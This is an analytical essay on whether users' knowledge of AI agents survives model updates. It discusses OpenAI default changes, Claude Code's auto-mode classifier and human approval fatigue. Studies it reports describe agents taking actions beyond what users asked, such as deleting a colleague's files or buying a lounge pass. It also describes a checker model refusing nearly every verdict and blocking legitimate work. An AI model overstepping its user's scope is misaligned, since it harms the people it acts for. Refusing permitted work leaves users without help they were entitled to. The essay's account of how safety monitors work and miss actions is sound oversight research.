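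One can infer from numbers like these that people who ignore most releases are not unsettled by them. Someone who never opened the model menu had no habits to revise when OpenAI added its reasoning model o3. The same is true of most new products, such as a dot, which nobody has until they set one up. Slow adoption protects users from the pace of releases for anything they have to choose.

But Altman also reported that after the launch the figures had risen to 7% of free users and 24% of Plus subscribers. They rose within three days because OpenAI had made GPT-5 everyone's default and given it a router, software that decided which questions needed reasoning, not because millions of people had learned a new skill. Platformer's *GPT-5 is alive* predicted that GPT-5 would give tens of millions of people their first contact with reasoning models.

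OpenAI then reversed the change for most of them. On 11 December 2025 it removed the automatic switching for free users and subscribers to Go, its cheapest paid plan, and gave them GPT-5.2 Instant by default, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* said the change affected hundreds of millions of users and suggested that, besides cost, OpenAI was responding to most people's unwillingness to wait several minutes for an answer.

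The 2025 percentages are hard to update because the menu they describe no longer exists. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that free and Go users now have a Think button for harder questions. On the Plus and Pro plans, one model gives both quick and slow answers, and a slider sets how much thought goes into each. The closest current equivalent to Altman's figure would be the share of people who press the button or move the slider on a given day.

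### Updates that nobody adopts

Researchers treat adoption as a decision, and Narayanan and Kapoor define it as one. That fits the electric motor, because a factory owner in 1905 chose when to buy one and it stayed the same until the owner bought another. But a hosted AI model runs on the provider's computers, so when the provider replaces it, everyone who used the old one gets the new one. A person can therefore be slow to adopt AI and still receive every update immediately.

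Someone on the free plan who read no news about AI between August 2025 and August 2026 still had their default model changed at least three times, to GPT-5 with its router, to GPT-5.2 Instant, and to GPT-5.6 Luna. Paying customers couldn't avoid changes by choosing a model and staying with it either. On 13 February 2026 OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and the original GPT-5, which was six months old, from ChatGPT, as Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026) reported.

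*To understand AI adoption, focus on the interdependencies* (Rinehart, 2024) recounts that the automatic telephone switchboard, invented in the 1880s, didn't replace the last hand-operated one in the United States until 1991. But subscribers didn't choose when to switch. When a local exchange changed over, everyone connected to it had to start dialling instead of asking an operator. The change was tolerable because it happened once, with notice, and people who had learned to dial could keep doing it for decades.

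Electricity suppliers repeatedly replaced their generators without customers noticing, because the voltage and frequency at the socket stayed the same. But when Southern California moved from 50 to 60 hertz in the 1940s, electric clocks built for the old frequency would run a fifth too fast until someone adapted them. Electricity had taken half a century to spread, but that slow adoption did not protect clock owners from the change. In Bansal and colleagues' terms, a new generator was a compatible update and the new frequency was an incompatible one.

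Narayanan and Kapoor have conceded part of this. They recalled that in the 1990s, when a computer was too expensive for them at first, people tried the internet at work or at a friend's house, so they had some practice by the time they got their own slow connection. They wrote in September 2025 that gradual deployment had given users a buffer, and that with AI this buffer is gone. But they described the result as a burden of extra decisions, with people constantly having to consider whether to use AI for something. Replacing a default requires no decision from the user. It also counts as deployment in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, and they hold that harm arises at the deployment stage.

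How much harm depends on how much people have handed over. As a rough estimate, the number of mistakes that slip through because of an update is

*N* × *d* × *e* × *t*,

where *N* is the number of people who have stopped checking some of their agent's work, *d* is how many unchecked tasks each of them gives it per day, *e* is the share of those tasks that the update breaks, and *t* is the number of days before they notice. Slow adoption keeps *N* and *d* small. It does nothing to *e*, and *t* may well be longest for people who don't follow releases and so don't know that anything has changed. The protection is real, but it wears thin as people delegate more.

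Updates can also help light users, as they helped the newcomer in the box game who accepted everything. In OpenAI's internal test on financial, medical and legal questions, GPT-5.6 Luna gave answers with at least one factual error about 62% less often than GPT-5.5 Instant did.

### Muse and the billion users

Meta's agent Muse looks like a counterexample to slow adoption. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts in a month and a half (CNA, 2026, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*). That is just under 3% of the two countries' population. Electric motors took nearly two decades to reach a roughly similar share in factories.

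However, people can have an account without delegating tasks, and Narayanan and Kapoor have answered this argument before. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* cited ChatGPT's reaching 100 million users within two months as an example of unusually fast adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that early growth mainly reflects curious people who will try anything with enough publicity, and that two months is too short for anyone to have changed how they work. They noted that a year later, ChatGPT had apparently only doubled to 200 million users.

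Growth since then has weakened this reply. OpenAI counted a billion weekly users in August 2026. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) suggests they are no longer mainly enthusiasts. It found growth across age groups, and users with typically feminine names made up over half of the total. These are the company's own figures for its consumer plans, and they exclude Codex. They show that very large numbers of ordinary people now use chatbots, but they give little indication of how many let an agent act for them.

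To judge whether slow adoption shields ordinary users, one needs to know how intensively people use AI, and the survey evidence on this is old. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a sympathetic but critical account of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, repeats their main statistic that in August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. That is 12 to 84 minutes of a 40-hour week, averaged over all workers. The survey predates dots, Muse and Claude Cowork, and an average doesn't show the few people who use AI all day.

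More recent accounts of everyday life are personal impressions. Lambert (2026), in *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, wrote in September, after a few weeks away for a wedding, that most people's contact with AI products was still marginal, such as amusing pictures and a better kind of search. Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, told a meeting of historians in November that people were adopting generative AI in the most ordinary way imaginable. Both may be right about the typical person but overlook a minority of several million people.

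Invented numbers for Muse show how this could happen. Suppose that one account holder in ten, or 1,000,000 people, lets the agent do one task a day unchecked, that an update breaks 1% of those tasks, and that people take two weeks to notice. That makes 1,000,000 × 1 × 0.01 × 14 = 140,000 mistakes. This is about one for every 70 account holders, and most would be trivial, such as a newsletter in the wrong folder. So an update could have little effect on the average account holder and still cause many mistakes in total. If half the account holders delegated ten tasks a day, the same update would cause 7 million mistakes.

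People who use AI lightly avoid the loss of skill that Jovanovic and Nyarko described, but mostly because they never acquire the skill.

### Will agents spread as slowly as motors did?

The comparison with electricity assumes that people must reorganize a great deal before they benefit from AI. Second Thoughts raises the possibility that AI will adapt to the job, whereas employers had to redesign jobs around earlier technologies. It also suggests that firms that adopt AI quickly could drive out the cautious ones. theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, extends the first idea, arguing that the whole dispute depends on whether AI can learn to do everything a person can, including managing other AI systems, because the slow human steps would then no longer be needed.

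Slow adoption may protect ordinary users at home the least, because they can hand over their email to an agent in an afternoon. The agent uses their existing inbox and existing websites, so it needs no new infrastructure. Most of what Narayanan and Kapoor list under adaptation, such as reorganising firms and amending laws, slows down hospitals and law practices much more than it slows down someone who wants help emailing a landlord or dentist.

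The latest statement of the "normal technology" position is mainly about institutions. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) repeat that human and organisational change, more than progress in capabilities, will limit how fast society transforms. They accept that slowing things down can provide valuable time, but object to preserving the status quo as a goal in itself. In the July keynote, Narayanan argued that the remaining barriers, from reliability to regulation, will be overcome through gradual adoption over decades, not by "the next model release on Tuesday". This is a good answer to predictions of mass unemployment next year, but it doesn't address the problem of a user whose agent has just changed.

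Narayanan came closer to that problem in a 2025 conversation that O'Reilly, a technology publisher, wrote up soon after users protested against losing GPT-4o. A change in a model's personality, Narayanan said, is "a whole new switching cost". A switching cost is normally what customers lose by moving to another product, but here the loss falls on users who stay. Narayanan treats this as one more reason diffusion is slow, which is plausible, but it also means that updates unsettle people who did not choose to change anything. Narayanan also said that users expect software to keep working the way they learned, and that AI launches which broke this expectation had gone very badly.

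Switching to another agent may also get harder. Narayanan and Kapur warn in *Up the Stack* that AI companies are moving from supplying models to selling whole products, and that their business customers could end up locked in. Households can be locked in the same way. Someone who has connected their mail, calendar and shopping accounts to one agent and taught it their preferences would have to start over with a competitor, so they might well put up with an update they dislike.

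## The view that safety should not depend on what users know

People who hold a third view doubt that users who know their agent well will catch its mistakes, an assumption behind both earlier views. They think users check badly even when the agent stays the same, so an update that makes their knowledge outdated removes little protection. They want providers to build the checks into the system, like a fuse that cuts the current whether or not anyone in the house knows how much a kettle draws.

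This view holds only if users are poor at checking an agent's actions under ordinary conditions and a machine is better at it. Anthropic has published most of the evidence on both points. In August it acted on that evidence and stopped asking many users of Claude Code, its agent for programmers, to approve actions one by one.

### Why people approve almost everything

Until then, Claude Code showed a permission prompt before most commands and file changes. Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%.

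A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because a perfectly attentive user would approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless. The rejection rate for plans is more informative. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for whole tasks, so they are willing to object to something they have read. But the two rates aren't quite comparable, since people may reject a plan simply because they want something else.

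Many users have also avoided the prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% have used a mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the text commands that control a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. In a much smaller study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" just to make prompts go away, and only three said they read prompts carefully.

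In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may reflect fatigue.

Reading a prompt carefully may not help much. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that user review contributed to 105. In 31 reports, the prompt showed a command but not what the command would do to the user's files. For example, a user who approves a request to run a setup script allows whatever the script contains. Most of the people in these studies work with software, and an ordinary user would probably understand even less of such a prompt.

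### A second model in the user's place

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a *classifier*, a second AI model that reviews the agent's actions and allows or blocks each one. Reading files and editing them inside the project folder generally need no review. Almost everything else goes to the classifier, which first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that leans towards blocking. If that decision is to block, the classifier reviews the action again, this time reasoning through the case before it decides.

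The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision. Anthropic gives the example of a programmer who asks Claude to "clean up old branches" (branches are separate lines of work on a program). The agent finds branches on a shared server and tries to delete them. The classifier blocks this because the request was vague, the deletion can't be undone, and the programmer may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

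When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to finish, or asks the user. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking for approval. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action in the prompt, according to Anthropic's documentation.

In the company's early tests, this process wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents. It let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

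A provider can correct a shared check for everyone at once, whereas each user has to learn about an agent's weaknesses separately. Anthropic hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to look for dangerous actions that the classifier missed, and then improved the classifier. On a fresh set of cases, the new version caught about half of the dangerous actions the old one had missed. It missed about 2% of those the old one had caught, which gives a compatibility score of about 0.98, far better than any of Bansal and colleagues' simulated updates.

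### The planted command

Anthropic's main evidence is an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, which it ran through a research vendor. The testers worked with Claude Code in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

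The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to work out the full results:

| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If a command had needed approval from both, the two together would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone.

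These figures also let us compare the harm of an update with the benefit of a better check. If an update made everything the testers knew about spotting dangerous commands useless, they would catch 143 fewer. The classifier caught 794 more than the testers did, so a provider that made both changes at once would still leave users much safer from commands like these.

The testers also got worse as a session went on. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. An update can't explain this decline, because it happened within single sessions.

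Anthropic sells the product and benefits when customers can leave it running, so it had an interest in this result. But it published the counts, and small design choices can't explain a gap of 75 percentage points. A bigger problem is that the testers were not working on their own projects. They had no files to lose, and someone who thinks a test environment is disposable has less reason to refuse a command. They also hadn't spent weeks learning how the agent behaved on familiar work. Experienced users may therefore do better than 13.6%, and may have more to lose from an update than the calculation suggests.

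### Flagged sessions from real use

Anthropic also looked at real use, where people have something to lose. It studied May and June sessions that its safety system had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded how much harm each action could do and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a company's live database. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

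This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode. Anthropic advises them to review high-stakes changes themselves. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who uses auto mode for most work but checks each action by hand when a session touches live systems. If many people do this, manual sessions will include more of the work that can cause serious damage, and they could show more harm even if both kinds of check were equally good. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, so they are not the rates for ordinary use.

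### Can better prompts rescue human review?

People do much better when they can understand the prompt. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond the assigned tasks, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The prompts described each action in plain language.

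Participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach, more than four times the rate at which Anthropic's testers caught dangerous commands. The studies differ in other ways too. Yan's sessions took about 11 minutes, and more than a third of the actions were overreach, so participants had less time to get bored and more reason to stay alert. Their performance would probably fall over months of use, when nearly every prompt is harmless.

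In a second group, a model reviewed the actions first and flagged doubtful ones for participants to decide on. It flagged all seven cases of overreach, but participants approved 46% of them. Blocking every flagged action automatically would have stopped all the overreach, but it would also have blocked three of the eleven actions that the tasks required.

A third group set its own rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most of the rules still called for a prompt. When asked, they approved most of the overreach, blocking only about 40% of it. Participants in all three groups nonetheless reported feeling highly in control.

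### What only the user knows

The classifier is good at recognising a command that would delete a database but has more trouble telling what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a request to tidy up a proposed change to a program doesn't give permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

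Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this weakness in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. They gave Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs or deleting old files. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete outdated experiment files without saying whose. The agent tried to delete a colleague's files, and its permission checker approved the deletion. Overall, the checkers approved 54% of such out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex.

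The benchmark is deliberately ambiguous, so these rates are probably much higher than in everyday use. The Claude Code figure also comes from only 24 actions. In 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the limit appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had looked up, so a stronger model couldn't have read it there. When Yang and colleagues gave Codex's checker a more capable model, it missed 82 of 84 actions, up from 77.

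The checkers missed far fewer of the same actions, between 8% and 26%, when a sentence stated the limits, for example that the agent could delete only the user's own files. When the agents repeated the tasks with the limits stated, they attempted nothing out of scope in 384 runs. Even with the limits stated, Codex's checker sometimes classified one of the old actions as probably not authorised by the user but approved it anyway because it rated the possible damage as limited.

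The same problem arises when an agent sends an ordinary user's landlord a polite email accepting a rent increase. The email deletes nothing and leaks nothing, so a check for dangerous actions is unlikely to stop it, and only the user knows that they meant to negotiate.

The classifier lacks information about the user's own affairs, which counts against the view that it makes the user's knowledge unnecessary. But this doesn't support the first view much, because what users know about their own affairs stays correct when the model changes. A user who writes "never agree to new terms with the landlord" doesn't need to know where the latest model makes mistakes.

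Users still need to know that the instruction is necessary and where to put it. In Claude Code, the classifier enforces a limit the user states in conversation, but the limit can disappear when the system condenses a long conversation to save space. Anthropic tells users who want a firm guarantee to put a rule in the settings instead. To permit a dangerous action, the user must name both the action and the particular thing that makes it dangerous. People have to learn these details for each product, and an update can change them.

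### Changing the default

On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans, starting the following week. The change brought auto mode to people who use Claude for email and documents. The experimental results may not apply to these uses, because Anthropic collected them on Claude Code and the dangers in an inbox are different.

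The new default also changes what existing settings do. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* explains how Claude treats a connected tool, such as an email account, in each mode:

| Setting for the tool | Manual mode | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Always allow | Runs | Runs without the check, unless the connector marks the tool as destructive |
| Needs approval | Asks the user | Runs unless the check flags the action as risky |
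| Always ask | Asks the user | Asks the user |
| Blocked | Does not run | Does not run |

Suppose someone set their email tool to "Needs approval" because they wanted to see every message before it went out. In auto mode, Claude can send messages without asking, even though the setting still has the same name. To restore the old behaviour, the user has to switch to Manual or choose "Always ask", which Anthropic is still rolling out. Anyone who last chose Manual in an app keeps it there. The new default applies to people who never chose a mode, who are probably the least likely to know what changed.

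The modes also have new names. "Ask before acting" became "Manually approve", or Manual, and "Act without asking" became "Skip all approvals". Even specialists have trouble keeping up. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) needed corrections on 26 August and 12 November. By the second correction, auto had gone from being the starting mode on three plans to being the starting mode on all plans.

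Anthropic warns Cowork users that the check can miss risky actions. When a task involves money, messages sent in the user's name or important files, Anthropic advises them to watch closely and review what Claude does, or consider going back to Manual. The advice is sensible, but it makes safety depend on the user again in the tasks where a household has the most to lose.

Fixed limits come closer to satisfying the third view. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* lists actions that Claude may not take in the browser whatever mode the user picks, including making purchases and creating accounts. Such limits protect users who don't know they exist, and they don't have to change when a new model is released. The drawback is that users can't have the agent shop for them.

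A classifier, by contrast, is a model that the provider can replace. Anthropic's ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when the company first described it and now runs on Sonnet 5 by default. When Yang and colleagues tried the more capable Opus 5.5 in its place, that model refused to give a verdict in all 197 cases that reached the second stage. Claude Code treats a refusal as a block, so the number of legitimate actions it stopped rose from 23 to 134 out of 224. This failure erred toward caution, but it would have suddenly made a working agent nearly useless to its user.

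### The case for keeping people in practice

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) also describe tired users in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, but draw a different conclusion. They argue that people supervise agents badly partly because of how companies build them, and that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that people will get worse at supervising as they hand over more of the work.

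Their argument builds on an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is when it fails. Users of an agent have to follow a long stream of actions while doing their own work. They begin to approve actions without reading them, lose track of what the agent is doing, and gradually lose the skill they need to judge it.

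Mitchell and colleagues add that training could make this worse. Companies may use approvals as a sign that an agent did well. If tired people approve whatever sounds confident, training will produce agents that write confident, easily skimmed summaries, which make careful review even less likely.

Auto mode's return to manual prompts is an example of what worries people who hold this view. Suppose an agent has worked alone for hours when the classifier blocks three actions in a row. The user then has to decide whether to allow an action the classifier blocked, having seen almost nothing of what led up to it. If the user approves it out of habit, auto mode resumes.

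Fewer prompts should leave people more attentive to each one, but that alone would not make the user a reliable last defence. Anthropic's testers did catch more when they had seen fewer prompts, yet their catch rate was only about 17% even early on.

Mitchell and colleagues want developers to require some deliberate effort from users. An agent could ask users for their own decision before showing its recommendation, or group related changes for review. Developers could also plant known errors, called *canaries*, to test whether people are still paying attention. Anthropic's planted command was in effect a single canary, and 86% of the testers missed it. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend automated checks for anything that doesn't require human judgement, so they don't oppose classifiers as such. They disagree with the third view about whether people should keep practising the checks that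 do require it.

The paper reviews other people's research and doesn't measure how agent users' skills change over time. Some of its evidence comes from quite different activities, such as a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with AI. Many of its remedies rely on an employer who can schedule breaks, rotate staff or appoint a separate reviewer, whereas someone who uses an agent to clear an inbox at home is the only reviewer. Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledge that users may dislike designs that make them think harder.

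They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Part of their answer is that agents are changing too fast to assume people will have time to adapt. They share this worry about frequent updates with the first view, but their main complaint would remain even if releases stopped.

The behavior of experienced users suggests that people can skip most approval prompts and still supervise an agent. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced users turn on automatic approval more often than newcomers do, but also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to have shifted from checking each command to watching the work as a whole. Someone who starts with automatic approval because it is the default may never learn when to interrupt.

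## Does experience with one version carry over to the next?

People who worry about frequent updates assume that experience with an agent loses much of its value when the provider replaces the model (a low α, in Jovanovic and Nyarko's terms). Researchers have found some indirect evidence on this by running old instructions on new models and by comparing people who had used an assistant for months with new users.

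### Old prompts on a new model

*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2025) reports a December 2023 experiment in which people tried to copy a picture by describing it to an AI image generator. The 1,893 participants included in the analysis each had 25 minutes to make at least ten attempts. The researchers randomly assigned each participant DALL-E 2 or a version of the newer DALL-E 3, without telling them which, and scored how closely the generated images resembled the original picture.

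People using DALL-E 3 scored 0.0164 higher on this scale, about a fifth of a standard deviation. They also wrote prompts that were 24% longer. The researchers later ran both groups' prompts through both models to find out how much of the gain came from the model and how much from the prompts.

| Prompts written by users of | Run on | Score compared with DALL-E 2 users on DALL-E 2 |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | DALL-E 2 | 0 |
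| DALL-E 2 | DALL-E 3 | +0.0084 |
| DALL-E 3 | DALL-E 3 | +0.0164 |
| DALL-E 3 | DALL-E 2 | +0.0020 (could be chance) |

The DALL-E 2 users' prompts scored 0.0084 higher when run unchanged on DALL-E 3, so the better model must account for that part of the gain, which is 51% of the total. The other 49% appeared only with prompts from people who had been working with DALL-E 3. Those prompts made no clear difference on DALL-E 2 because they described detail that only the newer model could produce.

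"About half" is a rough figure, because the reported significance level implies that the effect of the prompts could plausibly be anywhere from 0.001 to 0.015.

This is mostly good news for someone facing an update. The old prompts worked better on the new model than on the old one, so users would have gained even if they kept their prompts the same. People using DALL-E 3 also learned to use it within a single session, and adapting helped about equally at every skill level.

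However, each participant used only one model, so nobody using DALL-E 3 had to unlearn habits formed on DALL-E 2 during the experiment. Someone who had used DALL-E 2 for a year might have adapted to DALL-E 3 just as fast, or might have kept writing short prompts for months. The task was also unusually easy to learn from, since the target stayed on the screen next to the result. An agent's user rarely has the right answer to compare with, and a wrong email does more damage than a poor copy of a picture.

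A third group used DALL-E 3 with GPT-4 rewriting their prompts behind the scenes. This is the default for developers who use DALL-E 3, and it is meant to spare people from learning to write good prompts. The rewriting eliminated 58% of the newer model's advantage, because GPT-4 added unrequested details or changed the meaning. It was meant to produce attractive pictures, but the participants wanted faithful copies. A provider that tries to make users' knowledge unnecessary faces the same difficulty, since it has to guess what the user wants.

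Jahani and colleagues also offer a formula for how much effort people put into instructions. The quality of the result is

Q = 1 − e^(−θsx),

where θ is the model's capacity, *s* is the user's skill and *x* is the effort spent on the prompt. If each unit of effort costs *k*, the best amount of effort is

x* = ln(θs/k) ÷ (θs).

Jahani and colleagues state that this effort rises as models improve, but in the formula it rises only while θs is less than about 2.7 times *k*, the range where results are less than 63% of perfect. Beyond that point, the effort worth putting in falls as the model improves. So although people copying pictures in 2023 wrote more when they got a better model, people whose agent already handles most of their email may well write less when they get a better one.

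### Phrases that stop working

Real chat logs come closer to showing what happens when the version changes. In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) analysed about 140,000 chatbot sessions by 7,955 people between April 2023 and May 2024, separating what people asked for from how they phrased it. Most people settled on two to four ways of phrasing a request within about five sessions and kept to them. Those who wrote "please" in one of their first five sessions used it about 29% of the time afterwards, compared with 2.5% for everyone else.

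GPT-4 became available alongside GPT-3.5 partway through this period, and 246 people in the logs used both for several sessions. When they moved to GPT-4, their phrasing changed about as much as a beginner's does from one session to the next. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as a return to exploring, which suggests people don't just carry over their old habits.

The comparison has some weaknesses. It compares the last GPT-3.5 sessions with the first GPT-4 sessions, so the figure would also be high if people had swapped one fixed habit for another. The researchers also did not measure whether the new phrasing worked better. Most importantly, these people had chosen GPT-4 themselves and knew they were using something new. Someone whose default model changes overnight may have no reason to start exploring.

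The old phrases may also become less useful. *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig, 2026) tested popular prompting techniques on 195 programming tasks. Adding two worked examples to the request helped GPT-3.5-Turbo solve about 10% more tasks, but its successor GPT-4o only about 3% more. In Qwen, a Chinese family of open models, the examples made Qwen2 about 5% worse but Qwen2.5 about 2% better. These differences amount to a handful of tasks, and all the models are now old. Still, a user could hardly have predicted from one family what would happen in the other.

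The best-known advice about prompts is to tell the model to think step by step. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, November 2026) tested this on 36 models. The most accurate was Qwen4-Max, which the researchers ran with its reasoning mode off. On competition mathematics, the instruction raised its accuracy by only 2.7 percentage points over a request for the final answer alone. The model gave long answers to 79% of these answer-only requests anyway, usually with its working. When the researchers cut its answers short so that it couldn't reason, the same instruction raised accuracy by 16 points. So a user who still types "think step by step" now gains little from it, but doesn't lose anything by it.

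Other old habits can do harm. Ariel and colleagues tested 29 smaller models on school mathematics, showing them five example questions with answers but no working before each test question. The examples raised accuracy by 2.9 points on average when the models had no room to reason, but lowered it by 5.7 points when they were free to reason, because the models copied the short answers and mostly stopped working things out. A person who learned to paste in examples on an older model could therefore be getting worse answers from a newer one.

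### Six months of practice

In the March edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) compared people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with all newer users. The comparison used conversations from one week in February, and Claude judged from each transcript whether the conversation had succeeded.

The long-standing users succeeded about 5 percentage points more often, partly because they brought different tasks. When Anthropic compared people only within the same narrow task, such as valuing a particular company, the gap shrank to about 3 points. It was about 4 points when Anthropic also controlled for the model, the purpose and the country.

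Everyone in the experienced group had joined by August 2025, before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November and Opus 4.6 around the week of the sample. They must have learned some of what they knew on older models. If every update made experience worthless, they should have had no advantage over someone who joined in December.

But the gap may have nothing to do with experience. Anthropic warns that early users chose to sign up early, and that many may already have been programmers or other technical people. It also warns of survivorship bias, because the data leave out people who signed up a year ago and have since quit.

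Survivorship could make experienced users more successful on average even if nobody learns. As an invented example, suppose half of newcomers to Claude succeed 70% of the time, the other half succeed 50% of the time, and nobody improves. If half of the less successful group leaves within six months, the average success rate is 60% for newcomers and 63% for those who remain. Updates could widen this gap if the people who leave are those whose methods stopped working after an update.

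Anthropic controlled for task and country, so differences in those are unlikely to explain the whole gap. To separate learning from survivorship (less successful users quitting), a study would have to follow the same people through a release and measure whether their success dropped and how quickly it recovered.

The experienced users were also more likely to go back and forth with Claude, and less likely to hand over a whole task with a single instruction. That habit should carry over to a new version fairly well, because it doesn't depend on knowing where a particular version fails.

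### Knowing the task

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with the agent Claude Code by about 235,000 people, from October 2025 to April 2026. For each session, Claude rated how much the person seemed to know about the task, on a five-point scale from novice to expert.

The rating measures knowledge of the subject, not of programming or of Claude. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if they can say exactly which rules a script for reconciling accounts must follow and notice the month-end case it gets wrong. A senior engineer asking their first question about an unfamiliar programming language counts as a beginner.

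A session counted as a *verified success* if Claude judged that the person had achieved their aim and the transcript contained firm evidence, such as passing tests or the user's explicit confirmation. Anthropic compared sessions of similar kind and value from the same month:

| | Novice | Intermediate to expert |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
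| Abandoned after running into trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

Most of the difference is between novices and people with an intermediate grasp of the subject. Expertise adds little more, so a working knowledge of the task seems to be enough.

A person's occupation made much less difference. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other jobs. This five-point gap stayed the same over the seven months, although both groups became more successful. Managers did slightly better than software engineers. Anthropic suggests that skill in managing people may carry over to agents, or that managers may just be more likely to say so when they get what they asked for.

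Knowledge of the task probably outlasts knowledge of the tool. No update changes the rules for reconciling accounts, so whatever part of success depends on knowing them carries over to the next version. That part seems to be large. In one study, novices trailed everyone from intermediate upwards by 13 to 18 points, while in another, six months of experience with Claude added 3 to 5 points. The difference is big, though the comparison is loose because the two studies cover different products and define success differently.

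The other reason is that programmers' lead over other occupations stayed at five points during those seven months, although Anthropic released at least two major models in that time. If the lead had come from knowing the current version's quirks, each release should have reduced it until programmers learned the new version's. A steady lead fits better with an advantage based on knowing how software works.

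This second argument is weaker. The gap that held steady is between occupations, and Anthropic doesn't report whether the larger gap between novices and experts also held steady. Programmers, who are more likely than other people to follow releases, may also have lost part of their lead after each release and regained it within a week or two, which a seven-month trend could easily hide. The mix of users also kept changing as more managers, salespeople and lawyers joined.

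The ratings may also exaggerate the effect of expertise. Claude judged both expertise and success from the same transcript, and one sign of expertise was whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. A session that goes badly may therefore make the user look less knowledgeable than they are.

Evidence from a different activity supports the main finding. *Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reports that people's understanding of what a translation system could do improved as they used it, and that those who knew more French understood it better. Knowledge of the task may therefore help people both recognise wrong results and learn a new version more quickly.

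An ordinary user is an expert on some of the tasks they give an agent and a novice on others. They know their landlord, diary and friends better than any programmer does, but they probably don't know much about tax rules or insurance contracts, which may be why they want help with them. An update should do the least harm on tasks the user knows well. On unfamiliar tasks, the user has little to judge the agent by except how well it seemed to do last time.

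### Trusting a new version too widely

People also constantly have to judge whether an agent can do things they haven't yet seen it do. The growth rates that Zhu and colleagues report imply that someone with 20 chatbot sessions has tried about 14 different kinds of request. That leaves too few tries at each kind to learn how reliable the system is at it, so people have to generalise from one kind to another.

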